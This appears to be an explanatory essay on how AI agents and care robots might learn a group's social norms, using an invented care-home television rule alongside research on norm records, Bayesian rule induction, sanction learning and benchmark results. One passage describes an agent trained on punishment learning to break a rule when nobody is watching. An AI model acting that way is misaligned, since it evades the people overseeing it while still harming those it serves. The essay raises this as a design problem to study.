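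Malle and colleagues do not want robots to learn by trial and error among people. They also accept that some people will teach a robot badly on purpose, as users did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and they trust the rest of the community to make up for it. That trust is reasonable in a care home, where the staff know one another, but much less so for an agent that anybody on the internet can talk to.

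### A record for the television rule

An interview finding usually starts as a sentence such as "We always ask before we change the channel." To turn it into a record, the investigator has to find out who "we" are, whom they ask, and when they last failed to ask, and then compare the answers with what she saw. The invented survey and observations from the care home might produce the following record, assuming the residents confirmed the exception for the news.

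| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Common room, with at least one resident awake | Observation; bedrooms not studied |
| Roles | A carer acts; the residents who are watching should be asked | Interviews; one free list names Mrs Hall instead, still to check |
| Act | Changing the channel without asking | Observation sheet |
| Status | Forbidden | Interviews and survey |
| Strength | Of 40 staff, 34 believe most colleagues ask, 31 believe most think one should, and 12 think so themselves | Private survey; residents not included |
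| Exceptions | Switching to the six o'clock news | One carer, several residents, four observed cases |
| Usual sanction | Spoken objection in 3 of 8 cases, look or sigh in 4, nothing visible in 1 | Observation sheet, without the news |
| Source | One investigator, with a second coder for some incidents | Field notes |
| Date | March 2026 | |

The status could also have been "asking is required", which means the same to a person but might not to a robot. In Malle and colleagues' design, a requirement gives the agent a goal, while a prohibition only stops it from pursuing one. A robot required to ask might go from person to person offering to change the channel, whereas a robot prohibited from changing it without asking can comply by leaving the television alone.

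The strength field has three numbers instead of a single score because they support different predictions. The 31 suggests that most carers feel bound by the rule now, and the 12 suggests that it may not last.

Without a date on the record, nobody could tell when to check it. Six months after the March record, carers were asking before only half of all channel changes. A robot still relying on that record might correct a new carer for doing what half of her colleagues do, even if its own frequent asking offended nobody. A recount every few months would be enough for this rule, but a rule that depends on a particular resident's needs should be reviewed as soon as that resident moves out.

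### Two other formats

NormBank, a public collection of about 155,000 norms that Caleb Ziems and colleagues released in 2023, has a similar structure. Li and colleagues describe it as organizing norms by social and cultural context. Each entry combines a behaviour with a setting, people's roles and characteristics, and other conditions, and labels the behaviour as expected, okay or unexpected. Adding one condition can reverse the label, as six o'clock does in the television example. A designer could use such a collection to make a first guess about norms in care homes, but the guess would not include how strong a rule is in a particular home, what the usual sanction is there, or when somebody last checked.

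Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity covers only norms about passing on information, but describes them more precisely. It defines each norm by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A carer who tells the night nurse in confidence that Mr Lowe slept badly is doing her job. If she tells another resident's visitor, the sender, subject and information are the same, but the recipient and terms have changed, and she has broken Mr Lowe's trust.

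The care-home record would be a clumsy way to store an information rule like this, because it has no separate fields for the recipient and the terms. But a robot needs such rules even to learn the norms about television. It has to watch and listen to residents all day to notice sighs and frowns, and a log of who objected to whom could embarrass people if the manager or a relative read it. The designers should therefore write the information rules before the robot starts observing anybody.

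### Why a rule for people may not suit a machine

The record describes what carers may do, which may differ from what a robot may do. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) separates norms between humans from norms between a human and an AI system. In one of its examples, a guest in Egypt leaves a little food on the plate to show appreciation for the host. A chatbot would get this norm wrong if it advised a visitor to finish everything. Other norms apply to the chatbot's own conduct, such as a Canadian norm against raising somebody's wealth or relationships uninvited. Even when the same norm applies to humans and AI systems, people may hold them to different standards. The paper cites research suggesting that people expect less reciprocity with machines and may expect more deference from them than from other people.

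Researchers tested three chatbots on an existing set of national norms. They generated 40 prompts for each norm, varying what the user wanted, how the norm came up, and whether the prompt named the country. A chatbot violated a human-human norm if it encouraged the user to break the norm, and a human-AI norm if its own reply broke it.

| Chatbot | Human-human, country not named | Human-human, country named | Human-AI, country not named | Human-AI, country named |
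|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Naming the country helped Gemini with human-human norms but did not help the other two models. Violation rates were lower for Western countries such as Sweden than for China or South Korea. These figures are only a demonstration. Language models judged which norms were relevant and whether a reply broke them, and Cheng and colleagues leave validation by human experts to later work. They collected the replies in May and June 2025, and companies have since released much stronger models.

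The categories are also hard to apply. Cheng and colleagues label a Chilean norm "general" although it allows people to be late for a party but not for a business meeting. They classify any norm about physical actions as purely human-human for now, since an AI system would not be dining in a restaurant. But a care robot takes up space in corridors and passes close to people's chairs, so many of the norms it most needs are physical. Cheng and colleagues expect the boundary to move as AI systems become more capable.

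An early field study shows how much people's expectations of a robot can vary within one building. Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi reported in 2008 on a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot in several units. Staff in the postnatal wards fitted it into their work and their social life. In the medical units, where the corridors were busy and cluttered and staff had little tolerance for interruptions, people came to resent it, though it behaved much the same in both places. A designer who had interviewed only the postnatal staff, or had studied how human porters behave, would have had no warning of this resentment.

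For the care home, the investigator could replace Marta, the new carer in the television vignette, with a robot in half the questionnaires. If staff expect the robot to ask, just as they expect Marta to, the record probably carries over to the robot. But they might say that a robot should never touch the television unless a resident tells it to, or that it should ask the carer on duty because a synthetic voice confuses some residents. She should put the same questions to the residents, who have to live with the robot. People who have never met a robot are guessing how they would react, so she should repeat the questions after they have spent a month with one.

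### The argument that fixed values are not enough

The requirements so far assume that somebody will investigate each group and record its norms. An agent that works for thousands of people in thousands of places will often encounter norms that nobody has recorded. Developers currently rely mostly on two kinds of general training. In preference learning, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Developers also write principles and train the model to apply them. Gillian Hadfield, who has developed the idea of normative competence with several co-authors, argues that neither method is sufficient. Her argument can be set out in six steps.

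1. Instructions leave gaps. A manager who tells an agent to order supplies for the home cannot foresee that people on social media will accuse one supplier of dodging tax.
2. People fill such gaps with norms and laws, but these have gaps too. A rule general enough to cover many cases is bound to be unclear about some of them.
3. What settles a doubtful case is how the community classifies the act, and whether members would back that classification by penalizing it.
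4. These classifications differ between groups, change quickly and are often arbitrary, so an agent can neither learn them all in advance nor deduce them from general values.
5. Preference learning captures the opinions of individuals or an average of them, and a list of principles is a fixed text. Neither keeps track of what a group currently enforces.
6. An agent therefore has to work out a group's norms at the time it acts, and it needs a motive to comply with them.

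*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija, Hadfield and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the fourth and fifth steps. It notes that groups classify almost everything people do, since "you may read what you like" is as much a norm as "you may not read blasphemous books". There is good evidence that norms vary and change, from Reddit's moderators to the forgotten reasons behind the Glerks' berries. The third step is more controversial because it makes punishment central to what a norm is.

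### Punishment without police

That step comes from a theory that Hadfield developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast. In *What is Law?* (2012), they model a community that deters wrongdoing entirely through collective punishment by its ordinary members. The punishments are social, such as refusing to cooperate with the offender. Hadfield and Weingast explain in a later paper that they assume neither a central authority that can impose penalties nor people who are already inclined to obey.

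An invented example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a carer gains 3 each month in saved effort by never asking about the television, and loses 1 for each of her seven colleagues who refuses to swap shifts with her. Three refusals only cancel out her gain, but four make it better for her to ask. A colleague who refuses loses 0.2, because she may need a swap herself one day, so she has little reason to refuse unless she expects at least three others to do the same.

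For punishment to work, the colleagues also have to agree on which acts are wrong. Suppose only four are prepared to refuse, and two of them think the exception for the news includes the weather forecast afterwards. A carer who switches over for the forecast faces only two refusals, so she carries on. Punishment also depends on people doing their part even when others might manage without them. They may do it because each refusal shows that the rule still has support, and the rule could collapse if too many people left the refusing to others.

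In a small group, conversation may be enough to produce a shared classification, as it seems to be among the Ju/'hoansi. Larger groups often need a recognized body to decide doubtful cases. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, explains that for Hadfield and Weingast such a body, which states the classifications and can change them, is what makes an order legal. They also hold that people need more persuading to help enforce the law than to obey it. (AI agents may need similar bodies to consult, which a later section discusses.)

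The theory implies that AI agents can weaken a rule by not enforcing it. If robots replaced four of the carer's seven colleagues and swapped shifts with anybody, only three people could still refuse her, and the rule would lose its force even if every robot always asked about the television. Hadfield and her co-authors therefore want agents to help enforce rules, for example by declining to do business with a company that ignores court orders. That may be acceptable for a purchasing agent, but in a care home many people would object to a machine that penalized its colleagues. The "usual sanction" in the record describes what people do to one another and doesn't establish what a robot may do to them.

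Predicting punishment is also different from respecting a norm. Suppose a robot assigns a penalty of 1 to the delay from asking and a penalty of 2 to a spoken objection. In the record, 3 of 8 violations drew a spoken objection, so the expected penalty for not asking is 0.75. This is less than 1, so the robot will not ask. An agent that considered only the risk of punishment would also litter in the Athens metro, where passengers disliked littering but hardly ever punished it. Hadfield and her co-authors therefore require normative compliance as well as competence: the agent must avoid acts the group classifies as wrong even when nobody is likely to react. To do this, it needs to know how the group classifies acts, and where sanctions are rare it will have to learn much of that from what people say.

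### What can be said for writing rules down

Wynn and colleagues object that preference learning aligns a model with individuals, or with sums of individuals, and so misses group dynamics. This objection holds if the people comparing answers report their own tastes. Developers could instead ask them which answer most members of their group would find acceptable, and pay them for matching one another, as Krupka and Weber did. In the care home, this method would identify the norm that 31 of the 40 staff believe in, rather than the opinion that 12 of them hold. The result would still apply to only one group at one time, so the fourth step in Hadfield's argument is a more serious problem for preference learning than the fifth.

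Written principles are also more flexible than the argument suggests. One could be "find out the customs of the house and follow them". The agent would still have to find them out, so Hadfield's main point still holds, but a developer does not have to choose between principles and competence.

Current models also follow stated rules much more easily than unstated ones. Li and colleagues found that models largely comply once they know the norm and mainly have trouble inferring it from what they see. Wynn and colleagues put agents into a community that enforced one arbitrary rule and whose members also had some harmless habits. The agents copied the habits along with the rule, even when copying the habits was penalized. In one case the rule was to include a certain symbol in every message, and the agent concluded that a second symbol, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" were compulsory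 as well. A care robot that made the same mistake might see that the night nurse usually sits by the window and refuse to let anyone else sit there. For now, a page of records written by a person who knows the home would probably serve the robot better than its own observations.

People can also read a written rule and argue about it before the robot acts on it. A resident's daughter could object to a line in the record, but she could not inspect what the robot had learned from people's frowns over a month. Some of the norms a group enforces are unfair. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that people ask women more often than men to take on necessary but unrewarding tasks, and that women accept more often. If a robot learned from the staff which colleagues could be asked to stay late, it would repeat this pattern unless a principle of equal treatment overruled what it had learned.

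However, principles also have limits. "Treat residents with respect" does not settle whether an agent should ask before switching to the news, and a list long enough to settle every such question would be out of date before anyone finished it. Hadfield argues convincingly against relying on general principles alone, but the argument does not show that an agent could do without them.

### Leibo and colleagues on appropriateness

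Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, share Hadfield's doubts about fixed values but start from disagreement between people. They define a norm as behaviour encouraged by a widespread, conventional pattern of approval and disapproval, and a convention as something people keep doing because of precedent. In their model, a person's brain completes patterns much as a language model does, so someone who walks into a library behaves quietly because that is what usually comes next, without calculating what would happen if she shouted. They offer this as a useful way to explain why appropriate behaviour is often automatic, arbitrary and dependent on context, not as a claim about how people really are.

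They also distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to somebody in conversation. People recognize a violation of an implicit norm but have no agreed words for the rule. This is a problem for the record format, because interviews won't produce an entry for such a rule. An observer could measure how much room carers leave when passing an armchair and record the usual distance, but the right distance may depend on speed, noise and who is sitting there. A robot will have to learn some of this from people's reactions.

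*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) rejects the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that reasonable people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. It compares society to a patchwork quilt, in which courts, conventions and habits of compromise hold together communities that will go on disagreeing. An AI system should therefore fit the context it is used in, let communities customize it, keep adapting, and answer to several centres of authority instead of one. In their earlier paper, Leibo and colleagues warn that a single standard for every situation would produce a "lowest common denominator" that pleases nobody.

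A weaker premise would support the same conclusion. Even people who agreed completely about ethics would need a local rule about the television, just as they would need one about which side of the road to drive on. Designers who expect moral views to converge can therefore accept most of the practical advice. Communities that disagreed permanently would still need common limits. Leibo and colleagues rely on widely held procedural norms, and on condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, to keep communities from destroying one another. They treat these as practical achievements rather than timeless truths, but a robot would have to observe them either way.

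Their suggestion that an AI system can simply be told to behave like a human janitor is less safe. Cheng and colleagues' distinction between human and human-AI norms is good reason to doubt it, as is the hospital robot that maternity staff liked and medical staff resented. A janitor can prop open a resident's door and chat for ten minutes about football, but some residents would find the same behaviour from a machine unsettling, and others might want more of it.

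### Dividing the rules between designers, staff and robot

In 2019, Malle and colleagues recommended a hybrid approach. Designers build in a starting set of legal, moral and social norms, and the agent then updates it through instruction, observation and asking for advice. The later arguments support this approach, provided that some norms are harder for the agent to change than others. For the care robot, the norms might be divided as follows.

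| Kind of rule | Example | How the robot gets it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Do not tell visitors about a resident's health without permission | Designers build it in | Designers, within the law |
| Local rule | Do not change the channel without asking, except for the six o'clock news | Staff give it a dated record | Staff and residents, through the manager |
| Fine adjustment | How much room to leave when passing an armchair | It learns from reactions, within a safe range | Anyone it passes |

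The division protects the serious rules from bad teachers. A resident who enjoys confusing the robot could teach it to keep a strange distance from his chair, but not to reveal somebody's diagnosis. It also limits the damage from copied habits, since the robot could not add the night nurse's window seat to the local rules without a person's approval. However, staff have to maintain the records, and busy staff may let them go out of date.

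Some cases will not be covered by any entry. Suppose a visitor asks the robot to put the tennis on while two residents are watching a cookery programme. No fixed limit applies, and the record covers carers but not visitors or robots. The robot should leave the television alone and ask the carer on duty. If she says that visitors have to ask the residents themselves, the robot can suggest a new record with her answer, her role and the date, marked as one person's word until somebody checks it with the residents.

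## Getting an agent to learn norms from behaviour and sanctions

The care robot has three incomplete sources of information about whether visitors may change the channel. It can ask the carer on duty, watch what other visitors do, or change the channel itself and see who objects.

| Source | What an agent can learn from it | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Text seen in training | Norms that many people have written about, such as knocking on bedroom doors | Whether this home has them, and anything local or recent |
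| Stated rules | What somebody thinks the rule is, sometimes with the reason | Exceptions that nobody thought to mention, and whether people comply |
| Other people's compliance | What people usually do and avoid | Whether they do it because of a rule, a habit or mere convenience |
| Sanctions on others | That somebody objected, without the agent having to offend anyone | Which part of the behaviour drew the objection |
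| Sanctions on the agent | Whether people apply the rule to a robot | The same, and somebody has to put up with the mistake |

An agent learns norms best by combining these sources. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) suggests that a language model could supply an agent's first guesses about a group's norms, which the agent would then correct by watching the group. A model trained on text about many care homes might rate it fairly likely that staff ask before changing the channel, and very unlikely that they make an exception for the six o'clock news. In a home where staff do make that exception, the agent would correct the second guess after watching the common room for a few evenings.

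### Bayesian rule induction

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method infers rules from what others do and don't do. The reasoning is the same kind the carer used to work out a television rule from three rebukes, but a program does the arithmetic. The method has four steps.

1. List the possible rules and give each one a starting probability.
2. For each possible rule, predict how the others would act if they knew the rule and obeyed it while pursuing their own interests.
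3. Watch what they do, and raise or lower the probability of each rule according to how well it predicted their actions.
4. Obey every rule whose probability passes a threshold. (Alternatively, pick rules at random in proportion to their probabilities, obey those for a while, then pick again.)

The second step makes the method efficient. An agent learns a lot when hungry agents keep walking past a ripe apple, and nothing when everyone leaves a rotten one alone. The method also assumes everyone else already knows the rules. This is often false, but it saves the agent from working out what each person believes about the rules.

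In the care home, suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.1 that carers may not use their phones in the common room. It expects an idle carer to take out her phone in 5% of idle moments if the rule exists and in 50% if it doesn't. It then sees five idle moments and no phones. This favours the rule by

(0.95 / 0.5)⁵ = 1.9⁵ ≈ 24.8 to 1.

The starting odds were 1 to 9, so the new odds are 24.8 to 9, or about 2.75 to 1, which is a probability of 0.73. Next, a carer takes out her phone and a nurse tells her to put it away. If this incident is twenty times as likely when the rule exists as when it doesn't, the odds rise to 55 to 1 and the probability to 0.98.

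The factor of twenty has to cover both the carer taking out the phone and the nurse's rebuke. Carers take out their phones a tenth as often if the rule exists, so the phone by itself is evidence against the rule. If the factor applied only to the rebuke, the two together would favour the rule by only 2 to 1, and the probability would rise to 0.85. A program that counted the rebuke but left out the phone would be too confident that the rule exists.

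The first part of the calculation is also fragile. If the common room has a poor phone signal, carers might take out their phones in only 10% of idle moments even without a rule. Five idle moments without a phone would then raise the probability of a rule from 0.1 to just 0.13. A robot that doesn't consider the signal can mistake the effect of poor reception for a prohibition.

### Mistaking circumstances for rules

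Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated world with apple orchards, marked territories and a river that gradually became polluted, which slowed the apples' growth. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including one against picking apples in other agents' territory and one requiring an agent in the cleaner role to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps and judged 68 possible norms, accepting any whose probability reached 0.95. The researchers ran each condition 13 times.

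By the end, the newcomer had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. It had accepted roughly four real norms and nine false ones. Watching for longer led it to accept more of the real norms, but also a higher proportion of false ones. After a quarter of the time, it had accepted only 25% of the real norms, but 47% of the norms it accepted were real.

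Some of the false norms came from circumstances, as with the phone signal. The newcomer concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty, but the river never got that dirty because the cleaner kept it cleaner. Other false norms were probably harmless, since anyone who cleans the river when it is 30% dirty also satisfies a rule to clean it at 40%. The method evaluated each norm separately, so it could not account for one norm already explaining the evidence for another.

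The newcomer also missed a real norm. Farmers were supposed to pay cleaners in apples, but a farmer had to chase the cleaner across the map to do it, and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4. A robot in a care home could similarly miss the rule that staff must answer every call bell within two minutes, if they are usually too busy to follow it.

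In a further experiment, agents had limited lifespans, and newcomers who knew none of the norms replaced those that died. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties tied to a role, such as cleaning, did not reliably survive even with lifespans of 600 steps. All the agents could demonstrate the prohibition, but only one or two at a time had any given role. The agents also reconsidered which norms to obey every ten steps, so they often abandoned a duty before finishing it.

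Three learners that started with no norms and no experienced group to learn from also gradually came to share norms, many of which served no purpose. If one agent happens to avoid something, the others take this as slight evidence of a rule. They sometimes try obeying it, which gives the first agent evidence of the rule too. Robots in a care home could develop a rule this way that no human wanted, so a robot should not count other robots' behaviour as evidence of what people there expect.

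### Learning from public punishment

Earlier researchers relied on reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn rewards. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, put such agents in simulated worlds where they could fire a punishing beam at one another. Whenever one agent was in range of another, the whole group received a record of what the first agent had seen and whether it fired. Each agent trained a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) on these records to predict which behaviour the group would punish. The researchers also gave each agent a motive to punish whatever the group punished.

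This magnified patterns that began by chance. If some agents happened to punish one kind of behaviour early on, the others learned to expect the punishment and joined in. In two collective problems where each agent did best by leaving the work to others, groups with these classifiers had less free-riding and earned more per agent. But they did not always settle on the best norm available.

Vinitsky and colleagues aimed to start a norm, whereas a care robot has to learn one that people already hold. The researchers do, however, describe a shared database that could help with learning existing norms. Self-driving cars would record who honks at whom, so that a car could adapt to the customs of a new city. People could add to the record by honking, without explaining anything to the machine.

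The weakness is that the record counts it as approval when an agent could have punished an act but did not. In the Athens metro, passengers punished only 6 of 150 staged acts of littering, so such a record would contain 144 approvals of something that nearly everyone disliked. The classifier might still learn that littering is slightly more likely to be punished than walking, but it would class both as acceptable.

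An agent using Bayesian inference can interpret silence more sensibly if it knows how often people respond to violations. Suppose bystanders punish 4% of violations and never punish a permitted act. Silence is then 96% likely even if the rule exists, and it takes 17 silent bystanders to halve the odds of the rule. In the care home's common room, excluding the news, 7 of 8 unasked channel changes drew at least a look or a sigh. If that rate applied to another rule there, a single silence would cut the odds of that rule to an eighth of their previous value. The robot therefore needs the investigator's observation sheet, or its own count of responses to violations of rules it is already sure about.

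Agents that learn only from punishment may also learn to avoid detection. In Vinitsky and colleagues' worlds, agents could punish only those within range, but each agent's colour showed how it had recently behaved, which made it harder to escape punishment by moving away. A common room has no such marker, so a robot trained on residents' objections could learn to change the channel when everyone is dozing. It would then have few recorded sanctions despite still breaking the norm.

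Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents have less reason to hide because they pay for the violation itself. Each agent subtracts from its reward

P(rule) × cost of breaking it

whether or not anyone is watching. With a cost of 10, breaking a rule that the robot thinks 73% likely costs it 7.3. This makes secrecy pointless, but only for rules the robot has inferred. It also depends on the designers setting the cost high enough to outweigh whatever the robot gains.

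### The uses of a pointless rule

Two other simulation studies from this period suggested that arbitrary norms could be useful. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield argued in a 2019 paper that such rules show members whether their group still enforces its norms. In a care home, for example, a serious rule might come up once a month, while a rule about who uses which mug comes up every day. A new carer who sees people enforce the mug rule has some reason to expect that they would also enforce the serious one, and she gets this evidence without anybody being hurt. In their model, groups with such rules coped better when members' confidence in enforcement weakened.

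Raphael Köster and colleagues found a different benefit in 2022. Their agents gathered berries, including a poisonous kind whose harm came so late that the agents struggled to connect it with the berry. They avoided the poison better when others punished them for eating it. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry improved the group's results further, because the agents got more practice at enforcing rules. The researchers specified in advance which berries were taboo. Vinitsky and colleagues replaced this kind of hand-written list with a classifier that the agents learned.

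The two results suggest that a robot should not dismiss a rule as unimportant just because it has no evident purpose. If a robot ignored the rule about mugs, staff might take this as a sign that it would ignore other rules too. Neither result shows that a real group would benefit from inventing pointless rules, since the researchers chose how much punishers lost by punishing and what the punishment achieved.

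Later work has tried to make norm learning much faster. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast their newcomer's 300 steps with the millions that reinforcement learning needed. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of their method, because the newcomer started with a good model of what the other agents wanted and a list that included every correct answer. Language models start with much general knowledge and need no such list, so researchers now ask whether they can infer a local rule from a few conversations. Li and colleagues' *NormGym*, which the next section covers, is one test of this.

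### Refusals that give no reason

*Reading the Room*, by Wynn and colleagues, describes another test. A newcomer, the small language model Gemma 3 4B, discussed difficult multiple-choice questions with two GPT-5 nano agents that followed a hidden norm. The norm was one of 48, such as including a tick symbol, beginning with the invented word "gramblix", replacing "and" with "drendal", or using the word "true" exactly twice. The two agents shared their answers and reasoning if the newcomer's last message complied, and otherwise replied only "No response."

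Each run covered 50 questions with three rounds of discussion. At first the newcomer mostly watched the other two talk, but it took part more often as the run went on. The others' reasoning made the newcomer's own answers more accurate, which gave it a good reason to learn the norm.

With only a memory of its last ten discussions, the newcomer largely failed to follow the norms, and fewer than 30% of its answers were correct. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet, did little better at following the norms in the same position. Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a second model that edits the newcomer's messages before it sends them. They tried four versions:

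- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match the style of past conversations.
- Infer + Edit first writes down what the rule seems to be, then applies it.
- Contrastive compares the established agents' messages with newcomer messages that drew a refusal.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each of the other agents believes the norm to be, and how strongly each one enforces it.

The modules helped considerably, but part of the improvement may have come from telling the model what to look for. Three of the modules had instructions to find a rule and the fourth to match the others' style, whereas the newcomer itself was told only to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others would not engage. It would be useful to test the memory-only newcomer with one extra sentence saying that the group has an unwritten rule.

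Direct Edit, the simplest module, did best, following the norm 61% of the time. Results also varied widely by model, averaging 69% across the modules for Gemma 4 31B, 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 nano. These are fairly small models, so larger ones might do better. Some kinds of norm were much harder than others.

| Kind of norm | How often the newcomer followed it |
|---|---|
| Insert a symbol, an emoji or a fixed phrase | 61% |
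| Use a word at least a certain number of times | 42% |
| Control the length or structure of the whole message | 32% |
| Replace a word with an invented one | 30% |
| Use a word exactly a certain number of times | 17% |

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, because the paper reports an average of 79% for the tick-symbol norm in one place and 55% in another. The ranking also combines the ability to infer a norm with the ability to follow it. A model may correctly infer that it must use "true" exactly twice and then miscount. Miscounting cannot explain every failure, though. When the norm was to begin messages with the invented word "gramblix", Qwen3 8B with Direct Edit did so 62% of the time, but when the word was "zorbax", it did so only 2% of the time. The two rules have the same form, so the model had evidently not learned a general way to infer such rules.

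### Blaming the wrong thing

As the previous section described, Wynn and colleagues found in the same debates that newcomers copy the established agents' habits along with the enforced norm. Modules that followed the norm more often also copied the habits more often. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take sanctions into account, copied the habits somewhat less. Describing the norm correctly didn't solve the problem, because the description often included the habits too. In one case, the norm was to include a star symbol, but the Contrastive module inferred that every message had to contain "velmish", which was only a habit. It had attributed the refusals to the absence of "velmish" instead of the absence of the star.

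Wynn and colleagues next limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the established agents habits that would use up many of them, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying them has a downside, so a competent learner should have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. Instead, both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. For Gemma 4 31B, the best model, both fell by more than half.

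Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate behaviour without working out whether it is normative. This is to be expected of Direct Edit, which is instructed to make the message consistent with the patterns in past conversations, and a sonnet is one such pattern. The Contrastive module is a fairer test, but the evidence it was given was also poor. The established agents' messages contained both the norm and the habits, while the newcomer's rejected messages may have contained neither, so comparing the two sets cannot show which difference mattered.

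The newcomer needed a message that followed the norm without the habits. Suppose a message with a lightning symbol, a star, "side" and "velmish" gets a proper reply, and exactly one of the four is compulsory. The newcomer could identify it in two experiments, first leaving out the two words. If the message still gets a proper reply, one of the symbols is compulsory, and leaving out one of them would show which. None of the modules had instructions to plan such experiments, although Wynn and colleagues recommend that future systems work out whether a message would have drawn a sanction without a particular feature.

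A failed experiment in an online debate wastes one message, but one in the care home might upset a resident, so the robot should use the same reasoning to choose a question to ask instead. If it has seen a carer scolded after she changed the channel, turned up the volume and stood in front of Mr Lowe, it could ask her which of the three had annoyed him.

### What 3,456 crossings taught a language model

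Copying people also fell short in a study of movement, where there is no time to ask questions. For *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 96 people play a game in which one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car approaching the same crossing. Each player started with 50 points and lost some for every change of speed. Whoever crossed first gained 50 points. If they collided, both lost all their remaining points, and the driver lost a further 100 and the pedestrian a further 150.

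The researchers sorted the 3,456 games by the players' combined score and looked for what distinguished the good ones. They found three principles.

- Outcome predictability: it soon becomes clear who will go first. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where the p's are the chances that the pedestrian goes first, the car goes first, or they collide. Entropy is 1.58 when all three are equally likely and 0.57 when one has a 90% chance and the others 5% each.
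- Value alignment: one player claims priority and the other gives way. The researchers expressed each player's attitude as an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic). In good games, the two angles soon added up to about 90°.
- Advantage awareness: the player who is closer or faster usually goes first. Drivers also tended to go first when the starting positions were equal, perhaps because they had less to lose in a collision.

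Five language models then took over from human players at 6,924 moments in the recorded games, for two seconds each time. Given only a description of the game, four of them had a higher estimated risk of collision than people did, and the fifth reduced the risk by holding back too much. When Yang and colleagues added the three principles to the instructions, all five achieved a better balance between avoiding collisions and getting across first.

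Language models respond too slowly to play in real time, so the researchers trained small, fast networks to imitate DeepSeek-V4-Flash's decisions under different instructions. Another 24 people each played 72 games against these networks, 18 for each set of instructions. With the network trained on decisions made under the three principles, the average combined score was nearly four times what it was with the basic description, and 43% higher than when two people played each other. The human players' own scores were also higher against this network than against any other.

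Most of that improvement did not require the three principles. Telling the model to prioritise avoiding collisions over crossing first produced a combined score only about 11% lower than the principles did. The principles also came with practical advice for this game, such as to speed up if one starts with a clear advantage, so the fourfold figure compares a model given both principles and advice with one given only the rules.

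The researchers also trained networks directly on the human games, but none did as well as the network with the principles. The one trained only on the best games did worse than those trained on a wider range, probably because it had no examples of anyone recovering from a bad start. Results from four small networks are too weak to support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that imitation cannot recover the logic of human coordination, but they do suggest that an agent should see how people repair mistakes as well as how they behave when all goes well.

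The study is better evidence for giving models rules than for having them learn rules, because people analysed the games and wrote down the principles, and the models only had to apply them. In Bicchieri's terms, the principles are closer to conventions than to social norms, because the scoring gave both players a selfish reason to coordinate and neither had to think the other ought to give way.

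The players in the real-time games also did not know that all their opponents were programs. A care robot and a resident with a walking frame who meet at a doorway have a similar problem, but the resident can see that she is dealing with a machine. According to the third principle, the robot should go first if it is closer and faster. Many residents would still expect it to wait for them, and it could not have learned that from any number of games in which people believed they might be playing each other.

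## Testing whether an agent follows a group's norms

A care robot that goes through a doorway ahead of a resident with a walking frame may have failed for several reasons. It may not have known that people usually let a frail person go first, or it may not have predicted that the resident would mind. The manager may have told it to wait, but it followed the instruction badly. Or the home may have its own rule about doorways that the robot did not learn from watching the staff. Each failure needs a different fix, so the four abilities need separate tests.

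| Ability | Example in the care home | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing common norms | People generally knock before entering a bedroom | Have the agent estimate how people rate everyday acts |
| Predicting reactions | A resident is likelier to sigh than to shout when somebody changes the channel | Have it predict who would respond to a violation, and how |
| Following a stated norm | The manager explains the exception for the six o'clock news | Give it the rule, then a task that tempts it to break the rule |
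| Acquiring an unknown norm | Nobody mentions the exception | Let it watch a group that enforces a hidden rule, then give it the task |

### Knowing common norms

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. They used ratings from 555 Americans, who had each judged how appropriate 50 of the scenarios were, from 0 to 9. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 then estimated the average rating of each scenario. Its estimates missed by 0.68 of a point on average, and none of the 555 people's own ratings came as close to the averages. Three later models, tested in August 2025, came closer than at least 96% of the people.

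This comparison favors the models, because they estimated the average while the people gave their own opinions. If opinions about a scenario have a standard deviation of 2 points, people who answer honestly will miss the average by about 1.6 points, however well they know what others think. A 2026 follow-up by the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this advantage by having 320 people estimate the averages too. The six models it tested were still clearly more accurate than the average person.

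The models tended to make the same mistakes, however. Averaging several models' estimates therefore helped little, whereas averaging people's estimates helped a lot, and combining people with models worked best. If n estimates have errors of typical size e, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

e × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

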